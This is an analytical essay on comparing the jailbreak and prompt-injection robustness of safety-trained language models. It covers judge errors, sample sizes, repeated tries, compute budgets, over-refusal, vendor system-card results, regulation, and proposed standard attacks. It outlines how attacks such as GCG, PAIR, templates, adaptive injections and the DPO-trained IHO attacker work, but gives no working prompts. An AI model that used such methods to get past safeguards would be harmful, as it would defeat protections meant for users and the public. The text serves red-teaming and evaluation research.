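Most of the disagreement about Llama 3.1 arises because the rule recognised refusals typed with straight apostrophes but missed those with curly ones. It therefore counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals and 31 of Llama 3.2's as successful attacks. Removing them lowers Llama 3.1's rate to 21.2%, which puts it fourth, and raises the correlation with the main ranking from 0.38 to 0.82.

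The correct order of the seven models in the main ranking is also unknown. Phi-4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it read only the first 500 characters of each answer. A preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than Phi-4 did.

### Judges that err more on some models than on others

A judge can make many mistakes without changing a ranking, provided that it makes them equally often for every method. Let *q* be the true attack success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Then, on average,

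measured rate = *tq* + *f*(1 − *q*)

Let *t* be the share of successful attacks that the judge labels successful, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it labels successful. If *t* and *f* are the same for two methods, and *t* is larger than *f*, the method with the higher true success rate also has the higher measured rate. If *t* or *f* differs between the methods, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of answers correctly for both. If *t* and *f* are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not reveal the problem.

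The choice of judge also affected a comparison of two commercial models from 2024. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) re-examined published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. According to an automated judge, o1 answered safely 87.5% of the time and Claude 78.9%, a gap that chance would produce about 0.4% of the time. (They read these figures off a chart, so they are approximate.) When people labelled the answers, the rates were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance would produce 38% of the time. The automated judge had underrated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more than twice as much.

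Beyer and colleagues also ran two popular judges on 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks. The difference between the two judges' success rates varied by up to 25 percentage points across attacks and up to 24 across models. At least one judge must have been wrong, but we can't say which because they had no human labels for these answers.

Safety training can change a judge's error rate. Beyer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that judges wrongly flag answers from models with circuit breakers more often than answers from comparable models. That fits the odd result that circuit breakers seemed to make Llama 3 less safe on stored prompts, where Llama Guard was the judge.

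Judges' accuracy depends on what researchers test them on. Xu and colleagues compared several judges with human labels. A judge made up of several cooperating models came within 0.34 percentage points of the attack success rate based on human labels, Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points, and a single model asked for a yes-or-no verdict was off by 11.66. Typical mistakes were treating an eager opening such as "sure" as a sign of harm and misreading harmful content inside fiction. The most accurate judge used about 18 times as many tokens as Llama Guard, which helps explain why researchers often use less accurate ones.

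*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. On answers split evenly between harmful and harmless, four judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The test was unusually hard because it included only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded nearly all the obvious refusals. But flagged answers are the ones counted in a reported success rate. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate fell to last place after the researchers corrected for false positives.

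### How many requests a comparison needs

Even with a perfect judge, a small test can put methods in the wrong order. If attacks succeed on a share *p* of *n* independent requests, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 100 requests and a 20% success rate, this is 4 percentage points. If two methods face separate sets of *n* requests, the standard error of the difference between them is

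SE = √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*)

Suppose that the true rates are 20% and 25%. For a gap of 5 points to equal 1.96 standard errors, each method needs

*n* = 1.96² × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 534 requests

With that many requests, the measured gap would still fall short of the threshold about half the time. To detect the difference in 80% of tests, the tester must replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84, which gives about 1,090 requests per method.

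Beyer and colleagues report that jailbreak datasets usually contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often use just 40 to 159 of them. If attacks succeed 20% of the time against one method, they must succeed about 38% of the time or more against another for a tester to reliably detect the difference with 100 requests per method.

Showing that two methods switch ranks takes more data than showing that one leads, because it requires detecting two gaps in opposite directions. If each of two independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting its gap, the chance of detecting both is 64%.

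Testing both methods on the same requests can reduce the number needed. Some requests are easy to break under any method and others are hard, and a paired test removes this shared variation. Let *b* be the share that break only under the first method and *c* the share that break only under the second. The standard error of the difference is then

SE = √((*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²) / *n*)

Suppose 17% of requests succeed against both methods, 3% only against the first and 8% only against the second. The success rates are still 20% and 25%, but a paired test now needs only about 340 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If success against one method were unrelated to success against the other, only 5% of requests would succeed against both, and the paired test would need the same 1,090 requests as before. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula for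 paired tests with several answers per request. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, in controlled experiments, pairing results and averaging repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected. Other researchers can run a paired test only if the developers publish the result for each request, which is why the small gaps between the versions of Llama 2 with and without latent training remain unsettled.

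Ten answers to each of 50 requests provide less evidence than one answer to each of 500, because answers to the same request are not independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for this by grouping answers by request. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If so, a gap that a paper reports as two standard errors may be only about one.

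Comparing many methods at once makes false positives more likely. Seven models make 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally robust, about one pair would still differ significantly by chance at the usual threshold. Niloy and Rahaman found significant differences in 14 of their 21 pairs without correcting for this. Most of these probably reflect real differences in the labels, but some of the weaker ones may not remain significant after a correction.

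### More tries with the same knowledge

Even an attacker who learns nothing can retry a request. If a request succeeds with probability *θ* on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in *N* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *θ*)ᴺ. The success rate after *N* tries is the average of this probability over the requests, so it depends on how *θ* varies between requests as well as on its average.

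Take two invented methods. Under method A, 10% of requests break with probability 0.5 on each try and the rest never break. Under method B, every request breaks with probability 0.02 on each try. The success rates are

*S*(A) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.5ᴺ) and *S*(B) = 1 − 0.98ᴺ

| Tries per request | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% | B |
| 5 | 9.7% | 9.6% | Near tie |
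| 6 | 9.8% | 11.4% | A |
| 10 | 10.0% | 18.3% | A |
| 100 | 10.0% | 86.7% | A |

The ranking reverses at the sixth try, even though the attacker knows no more than before. A researcher who compared one try by a naive attacker with 100 tries by an informed one might well attribute the reversal to the attacker's knowledge. A company that suspends customers after two or three suspicious requests should prefer B, while a developer releasing the weights should prefer A.

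Real success rates also grow at different speeds as the number of tries increases. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 requests. One made random changes to letters and capitals, and the other was ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM did better on a single try, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, the success rate was 92.6% for the random changes and 75.2% for ADV-LLM. Rankings of defences can reverse in the same way.

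Feng and colleagues describe the spread of *θ* with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the success rate is then approximately

*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − *kN*⁻ᵃ

where *k* and *a* depend on the shape of the curve. When many requests are almost unbreakable, *a* is small and the success rate climbs slowly. From 100 tries per request, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler calculation. However, the model assumes that every request breaks eventually. It would predict a continuing rise for method A, whose rate stops at 10%.

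Published comparisons often give attacks different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which GCG succeeded on 31% of requests and a rival attack on 89%. GCG had one answer per request, while the rival counted as successful if any of 392 answers succeeded. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers about 98% of the time.

They also put plain requests to Llama 2 7B chat 50 times each, with the model set to vary its answers widely. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods used the same requests and a similar number of tries, and most of the methods succeeded less than 60% of the time on this model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeating a plain request can evidently work as well as many sophisticated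 attacks.

Beyer and colleagues point out that repeated tries also multiply the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, then with 100 tries per request it will flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave harmful help.

The advantage of knowing about a defence can also depend on the attacker's budget. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares attackers who choose prompts with the defence in mind to attackers who ignore it. On two Gemma models, knowing about the defence gave a large advantage at every budget. On Qwen 3.8, the informed attacker did worse than the uninformed one with four or eight trial runs for choosing a prompt, and slightly better with 16. The effect is small, since the risks on Qwen were all below 5%, but it shows that a tester with a small budget can miss this advantage entirely.

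*Fair ASR* (2026) notes that shared datasets and judges do not equalise attackers' resources, because many researchers keep each attack's original settings. It therefore gives every attack the same number of calls to the target. Even with equal calls, results can depend on the attack's software. When Beyer and colleagues corrected how their GCG program handled an invisible character, its success rate on Llama 2 7B chat rose from 63% to 91%. Andriushchenko and colleagues had reported a GCG success rate of only 3% against the same model. The tests differ in several ways, including that Beyer and colleagues left out the system prompt and counted a success at any step of the search. Still, much of the model's apparent resistance to GCG may have come from how people ran the attack.

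### Scoring by attacker computing

When an attack budget is measured in tries, a GCG step, which checks over a hundred candidate prompts, counts the same as filling in a template. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts the arithmetic operations used by every model the attacker runs. Running a model with *P* weights on *L* tokens takes about 2*PL* operations. One of the paper's scores, where higher is better for the defender, is the average computation used per request by the time attacks have succeeded on half the requests.

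The experiments used 200 HarmBench requests, with up to ten steps per attack and ten repetitions. The first three rows below are successive training stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented model based on Llama 3.1 8B. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with further reinforcement learning for safety. Each cell gives the attack success rate after ten steps, followed in brackets by the computing needed to reach 50%, in trillions of operations.

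| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, supervised | 31% (not reached) | 42% (not reached) | 50% (52.4) |
| Tulu 3, plus DPO | 52% (521.2) | 75% (79.9) | 67% (40.9) |
| Tulu 3, plus reinforcement learning | 54% (503.6) | 79% (72.4) | 90% (25.7) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% (not reached) | 98% (31.3) | 86% (21.2) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% (189.0) | 75% (44.8) | 83% (24.5) |

For Tulu 3, the supervised stage is the most robust under every attack and by both measures, so preference training does not always add resistance. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that the rewards in the last stage favoured completing tasks over careful refusals.

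The ranking of the two Qwen models depends on the attack. SafeRL does worse than the original under GCG, which uses the model's weights, and better under PAIR, which does not. This reversal does not establish that the safety training fails against better-informed attackers, because GCG fails the consistency check on both models and SafeRL has the better worst-case score (83%, against 98% for the original; lower is better). Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to SafeRL's training on attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's strings do not resemble.

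Under PAIR, the ranking of the two models also depends on how much compute the attacker uses. The original model was more robust at small budgets, while SafeRL, the safety-trained version of that model, was more robust at larger ones, even though the attacker's knowledge and access stayed the same.

Computation is a fairer measure of an attack's budget than the number of tries, but it can also distort comparisons. Breaking Qwen2.5 7B with GCG took 20 times as much computation as breaking the 0.5B version. The larger model has about 15 times as many weights, so most of the increase comes from running a larger model. This does not affect comparisons between models of equal size, like those in the table. Computation also leaves out human effort, which was the main resource used in many of the most successful attacks on defended models. None of the three attacks was adapted to a defence, so the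 figures are probably too favourable to the defenders.

An average over requests can also hide differences between subjects. Attackers using templates against SafeRL needed about five times as much computing to succeed on half of the harassment requests as on half of the cybercrime requests. SafeRL did better than the original model overall, but attackers got more success per unit of computing against SafeRL than against the original on cybercrime and illegal activities.

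### Needless refusals and lost ability

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0%. Xu and colleagues make the same point about a defence that always gives safe but uninformative answers. Safety training sets how readily a model refuses, and a more cautious model stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. Two methods can therefore differ in attack success simply because their developers chose different levels of caution.

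Checking whether a model seems safer only because it refuses more requires a second test, on harmless requests that look dangerous. In the comparison of o1 and Claude, o1 answered 232 of 250 such requests and Claude answered 222. The difference could be due to chance, but o1's apparent lead in safety did not come from refusing more. According to Beyer and colleagues, many developers of defences report only whether the model can still do tasks such as mathematics, which reveals little about needless refusals.

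Poorly chosen test requests make the problem worse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published test set. Under OpenAI's rules, one was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A method that made a model refuse all political questions would have gained up to nine points out of ten for refusing requests it arguably should have answered.

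Needless refusals can also cause a ranking change that looks like an effect of attacker knowledge. A model trained to refuse anything unusual will do well against old jailbreak prompts because many of them look strange. It loses its lead when an informed attacker writes ordinary-looking prompts or removes the refusal direction. The method is weaker against that attacker, but its early lead may have come from caution that a developer could also have added to the rival method.

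Safety training can also lower measured attack success by damaging the model, because a damaged model's answers can be too poor to count as harmful. This may have happened with TAR. Xu and colleagues found that circuit breakers slightly lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on some ordinary tasks, but not by enough to explain their effect on attacks.

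## What developers and governments currently test and require

When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a long report on how the model did in safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed attack set and with adaptive attackers. It switched off the product's classifiers and other external safeguards, so the results depend on the model itself. They still don't isolate the effect of a safety training method, because OpenAI also changed Astra's pretraining data.

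### Old attacks favour the newer model

For the fixed set, OpenAI had attacker models, including GPT-Red, write prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity to jailbreak its earlier models. Astra refused most of the prompts, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer. OpenAI says this is expected, because the attackers designed the prompts to break earlier models.

The newer model could therefore score higher even if the two were equally robust. Jain and colleagues' replayed injections worked in 67% of trials on the same model and 12% on a different one. If two equally robust models behaved like that, the older one would resist 33% of the attacks collected from it, and the newer one would resist 88%. Attacks probably carry over better between successive models from one company, which would make this bias smaller.

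In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests also came from attacks on older models, the bias could explain much of the 32.5-point lead. Confidence intervals, which OpenAI gives for the fixed set, wouldn't reveal this bias because they account for chance variation but not for which models the attacks were designed against.

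OpenAI did guard against models that had only learned to recognise their training attackers, as R2D2 had with GCG. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so such a model should do badly on that half. But this attacker also targeted older models, so the bias towards Astra remains.

### Attackers that adapt to Astra

OpenAI's second jailbreak test is better evidence that Astra improved. Its attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. They came from internal red-teaming exercises, and OpenAI says they are quite different from the attackers used in training. OpenAI describes what they can do in a conversation, but not whether they know how it trained the model.

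In OpenAI's test, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. OpenAI plots the pass rate against *n*, which shows whether the ranking of two models changes as the attacker makes more attempts. Astra did better than the earlier models, but all the models tested were OpenAI's, so the results don't show how it ranks against competitors' models.

The card also covers prompt injection, where the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. The success rate of OpenAI's automated indirect injections against Astra was 0.21%, down from 3.77%, an 18-fold fall. On 1,810 stored attacks from Gray Swan's contests, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, roughly a threefold fall.

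The number of attempts explains some of this difference, because the first pair of figures is an average per query. But if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, 15 attempts would turn the first pair into about 44% and 3%, which is still a 14-fold fall. The difference may also arise because OpenAI trained Astra with the same GPT-Red approach it used for the internal test. I put more weight on the threefold figure because the Gray Swan attacks came from outside the company. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of training either, since OpenAI ran the test on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

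OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models do so well on them, which makes long-term comparison harder. In its section on harmful requests, OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change.

### The same Claude model at 0% and 79%

In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of prompt injections depended heavily on where the model was working. VentureBeat reports that injections in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

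If every scenario had been equally hard, a 17.8% chance per attempt would have produced a success rate of about 86% after ten attempts. The actual rate was still lower than that after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. A company could truthfully quote anything from 0% to 78.6% for this model, depending on the setting and the number of attempts.

Results for one setting can also exaggerate the difference between two models. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, a fivefold difference, with 200 attempts per scenario. Yet Anthropic summarized the new model as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 across its tests of attacks on agents.

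The ranking of Anthropic's models can also depend on the length of the conversation. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns. The safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's website improved its answers in both kinds of test, so an attacker who reaches the model through an API without those instructions faces weaker safeguards.

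Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Fable could therefore resist more jailbreaks than Mythos in a test without any difference in safety training. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, but that result may not be due to safety training alone, because safeguards outside the model may have stopped some of the attacks.

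### Comparing one company with another

The prompt injection figures for GPT-6 Astra (0.21%) and Claude Fable 5 (0.41%) cannot be meaningfully compared, because the attackers, tasks and ways of counting attempts all differ. They therefore don't show that GPT-6 Astra is about twice as robust.

| Published result | Attacks | What the score counts | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed jailbreaks | Written earlier by attacker models | Share of attacks refused | OpenAI's own |
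| GPT-6 Astra, long conversations | Adaptive attacker models | No unsafe help in any of *n* attempts | OpenAI's own |
| GPT-6 Astra, internal injections | OpenAI's automated attackers | Average per query | OpenAI's own |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan injections | Stored attacks from contests | Any success within 15 attempts | Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Fable 5, coding injections | Adaptive | Success rate, with 200 attempts per scenario | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 |

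Gray Swan's tests come closest to a common standard, because both companies report results from them. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's injection benchmarks. Comparing it with Astra would require the same benchmark version, number of attempts and policy on safeguards. Because the benchmark uses stored attacks, the comparison could also favour whichever company's models had contributed the fewest of them.

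### Google's tests of Gemini

Google runs a set of automated attackers against successive versions of Gemini rather than relying on stored attacks. The attackers try to make the model leak a user's private information, and they revise their injections according to how it responds. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes this approach and explains why they use it.

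Several defences that don't retrain the model, including spotlighting, performed well against fixed injections but much worse once the attackers adapted. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on injections its attackers had produced. This made the model more resistant with little effect on its ordinary abilities, though adaptive attacks could still succeed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was nevertheless the easiest of 13 models to break in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. The two results are compatible because Google compared Gemini with earlier versions under its own automated attackers, while the contest compared it with other companies' models under human attackers. Adversarial training may therefore have improved Gemini without making it as hard to break as its competitors.

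### What outside testers can see

Some companies also let outsiders test a model before release. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, describes one such assessment in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received access on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

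SecureBio tested several versions of the same model. One had the full production safeguards. Another had no biological classifiers, which left only the model's own refusals. A third had neither classifiers nor refusals, so that testers could measure what the model could do if every safeguard failed.

The most important finding came from an early copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading biological screening, although the corresponding version of GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests. With production safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused the task throughout the assessment. A tester with access only to the finished product would have seen only refusals and missed that the newer model itself had become less likely to refuse.

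Finding this required only the ability to switch off one layer of protection, so access to different versions of a system can matter more than the attacker's sophistication. Such access is particularly useful for comparing safety training methods, because classifiers can bring every method's measured attack success rate close to zero.

After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. This shows that OpenAI fixed the behaviour SecureBio had found. It is weaker evidence of how the model handles other requests, because OpenAI knew by then which task the model had failed.

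### A government test with new attacks

Government testers have measured the effect of replacing old attacks with new ones. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. "Agent hijacking" is the institute's term for indirect prompt injection against an agent. The testers attacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, in AgentDojo's simulated workplace.

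The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the US and UK institutes then used a sample of the users' tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tried them on other tasks that they had not seen. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and this rise can't be explained by attacks fitted to particular tasks.

The institute also varied the number of attempts. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The two experiments used different averages, so comparing the 70-point and 23-point increases doesn't show how much better attacks matter relative to more attempts. The test covered only one model, so it provides no evidence of a rank reversal. It does show that a government relying on the old attacks would have greatly underestimated the danger.

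### What the rules require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required adversarial testing since August 2, 2025. It applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The article doesn't specify the attacker's knowledge, access or budget. Testing with only old prompts would be adversarial testing of a kind, but a developer would struggle to show that it reflected the state of the art.

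Companies can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, safeguards should be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Developers also have to take into account how they release a model, so a company that publishes the weights has to consider tampering.

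The code also calls for evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse the model. This is close to requiring an adaptive test, since real attackers adapt. But the developer decides which attackers are relevant and how capable they are, so two companies could both comply while assuming attackers with very different budgets.

Under the UK AI Security Institute's February 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, a developer should first state what its safeguards are meant to prevent and which attackers they are meant to stop, then collect evidence that they do so. NIST's January 2025 draft guidance on misuse risk likewise starts from profiles of the people who might misuse a model. Both documents are voluntary, and a developer following either could justify a modest test for a modest threat, provided that it said so.

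Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and use outside parties to check whether the safeguards work. The law does not define a standard attacker for these checks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, although it protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The rule could cover a claim that a model is "more robust" if the claim concerned, say, help with biological weapons. It is uncertain whether a claim based only on old attacks would count as misleading, and this might depend on whether the developer disclosed which attacks it had used.

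These rules mostly address whether a particular model's risks are under control, not whether one model or training method is better than another. SB 53 would probably allow a developer to claim that a model is "more robust" based only on reused attacks, if it described the test accurately. The UK principles and NIST's draft can't forbid such a claim, but it would fit badly with their advice whenever the likely attackers can adapt. The EU's code is the hardest to reconcile with reused attacks alone, because it calls for tests that match what real attackers can do. Even under the code, a developer could meet the standard for its own model and then compare it with a rival on an old list of prompts.

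## What a fair comparison should require

A regulator would have to say which attackers a comparison must include to rule out comparisons like that one. Researchers have defended four answers: the strongest informed attacker, the attacker a product will face, one standard attack for every method, and a full profile of results across attackers and costs.

### The strongest informed attacker

Nasr and colleagues want developers to test every defence against an attacker who knows its design and has ample computing power. The assumption that the attacker knows the design goes back to 1883, when Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher's design must not need to stay secret and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. A cipher can meet this requirement because only a short key has to stay secret, and an army can replace a stolen key far faster than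 a whole design.

A safety training method has no secret key that can be replaced, so once attackers learn how it works, the developer can restore secrecy only by retraining the model in a new way. A test that assumes an ignorant attacker therefore measures a protection that the developer could lose in a day. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence that stops almost every attack in a published test set often turns out to be one of the least able to withstand a new attack.

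The main objection to testing with the strongest attackers is that they beat nearly every method, so the results can't rank the methods. Nasr and colleagues largely accept this. In their view, a test can prove that a defence is broken but never that it is robust. Testing with the strongest attacker is therefore a good way to reject a method, but a poor way to choose between two methods that both fail.

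### The attacker a deployment will face

A company choosing a method for a product has little reason to protect against attackers the product will never face, especially if doing so causes more needless refusals. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) builds its comparison around one realistic attacker, a user who sends single messages and sees only the finished answers. It tests 19 attacks and 15 defences, which are filters and protective prompts. Every attack has the same access, attacks of the same type get the same number of queries, and the comparison excludes any defence that makes the model much less useful. These rules would suit safety training methods too.

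Fenaux and colleagues similarly argue that transferred attacks are the most realistic threat to image classifiers, because companies usually keep their weights private and can limit queries.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to predict the attacker, and a developer can predict one that suits its own method. Real attackers also adapt to the product they are attacking. Luo and Han chose their five main attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. They saw no good alternative, because picking attacks for each defence would look like cherry-picking and testing every attack on every defence would take too many resources.

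Their preliminary results show how much the choice of attack matters. One transferred attack, DSN, succeeded on 97% of requests against Llama 2 and 30% against Llama 3. Another, tested with the same requests, judge and 15-query budget, succeeded on 2% against Llama 2 and 100% against Llama 3. Both attacks are realistic, but a tester who used only one would rank the two models in the wrong order for the other.

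### One standard attack for every method

AutoAttack gave image researchers a common test. *All you need to break LLMs* (2026) proposes an equivalent for jailbreaks, called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO). An attacking model writes a short text for each harmful request, the target model responds, and a judge scores the response for harm from 0 to 1. IHO then pairs high-scoring texts with low-scoring ones and uses DPO to train the attacking model to prefer the high-scoring kind. It repeats this process with the improved attacker.

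IHO has access only to the target's finished answers. It is adaptive in the sense used here because it tunes itself to each target, although nobody redesigns it by hand for each defence.

The researchers tested IHO on three safety training methods with 100 requests. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the attack success rate on the 60 requests used to train IHO, and the second is the rate on the other 40. Jailbreak-R1 is an earlier attack that also uses a trained attacking model, and Inpainting is the untrained attack that IHO starts from. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings.

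| Attack | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | Continuous adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0%, 0% | 10%, 10% | 2%, 0% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 13%, 17% | 22%, 38% | 42%, 45% |
| Inpainting | 32%, 25% | 17%, 23% | 12%, 23% |
| IHO | 62%, 72% | 55%, 45% | 57%, 53% |

Circuit breakers rank first under Jailbreak-R1, which was the strongest earlier attack on average, and last under IHO. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training both use versions of Llama 3 8B, but the paper's appendix lists the third method's model as Llama 2 7B, which makes that method hard to compare with the other two. Over all 100 requests, circuit breakers are about 13 points ahead of latent adversarial training under Jailbreak-R1 and about 15 points behind it under IHO. Each gap is slightly more than two standard errors if the rates are independent.

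The second half of that reversal depends on the judge. On the 40 new requests, IHO succeeded against circuit breakers on 11 more requests than against latent adversarial training according to the main judge, but on only three more according to a second one. When a person labelled answers from circuit breakers under Inpainting, the success rate was 11.7%, compared with 36.7% under the main judge. The researchers did no such check for latent adversarial training, so it is still unclear which of the two methods holds up better against IHO.

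A standard attack has the advantage that everyone faces the same test and anyone can repeat it. IHO also beat every earlier attack in the study on all three trained models. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed filter, it succeeded on 85.0% of requests, compared with 27.5% for the better of two earlier attacks.

IHO isn't always the strongest attack. On one undefended Qwen model, Jailbreak-R1 did slightly better on the training requests. The budgets were also less equal than they look. Each attack could draw 512 answers per request from the target, but this limit doesn't appear to include the thousands of answers that IHO collects in each round of its training.

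A bigger worry is that developers would train against the standard, as R2D2's developers did with GCG. Nasr and colleagues warn that defenders shouldn't treat their attacks as a target. IHO is less exposed to this than a stored list of prompts, since it trains a new attacker for each model. But the attacker learns only from answers that the judge scores as at least partly harmful, so it would learn very little from a model that rarely gives such answers, even if another attack could find a serious weakness in that model.

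This would be the text equivalent of gradient masking, and the GLM results are weak evidence of it. An attacker trained on a Qwen model and then transferred to GLM succeeded on 37 of 40 requests (92.5%), three more than the attacker trained on GLM itself managed on the same requests. The researchers suggest that the less robust Qwen model gave its attacker more feedback to learn from, but chance could also explain a gap this small.

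*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published attacks into runnable programs. It reports that an attack's success depends strongly on the model, and it recommends using a small but varied set of attacks rather than a single representative one.

### A full profile across attackers and costs

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and concluded that no single safety score is adequate. They want developers to fix the number of attempts in advance, test an identified version of a model, and report its abilities, its robustness and the developer's openness separately. For safety training methods, a similar report would be a table with a row for each attacker and columns for the success rate, the effort needed and the effect on ordinary users. The effort column could use scores based on the amount of computing the attacker uses.

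A table with a separate row for each type of attacker lets readers use the results that apply to them. A company that serves a model through an interface can look at the results for attackers without the weights, while a developer about to publish the weights can look at the results for tampering. The table would also show rank reversals that an average would hide.

A profile also takes the most resources of any option, and it lets a developer advertise whichever row looks best. It therefore needs a rule about which claims its rows support.

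### What secrecy is worth

The four positions disagree most about whether to count secrecy as protection. MELON shows that secrecy can help, since the search attack's success rate rose by 19 percentage points when the attacker knew how the defense worked. Fenaux and colleagues studied a much smaller secret, whether an image classifier has had defensive training at all.

One study treated the problem as a game in which the company decides whether to deploy a defended classifier and the attacker decides whether to develop the attack on a defended practice model. The table gives the classifier's error rate under one of the study's nine attacks on ImageNet.

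| Attacker's practice model | Company deploys undefended | Company deploys defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the company announces that its classifier is defended, the attacker uses a defended practice model and causes 36.41% errors. If the company keeps quiet, it can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let *q* be the probability that it deploys the undefended classifier. The attacker gains nothing from either choice of practice model when

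58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*)

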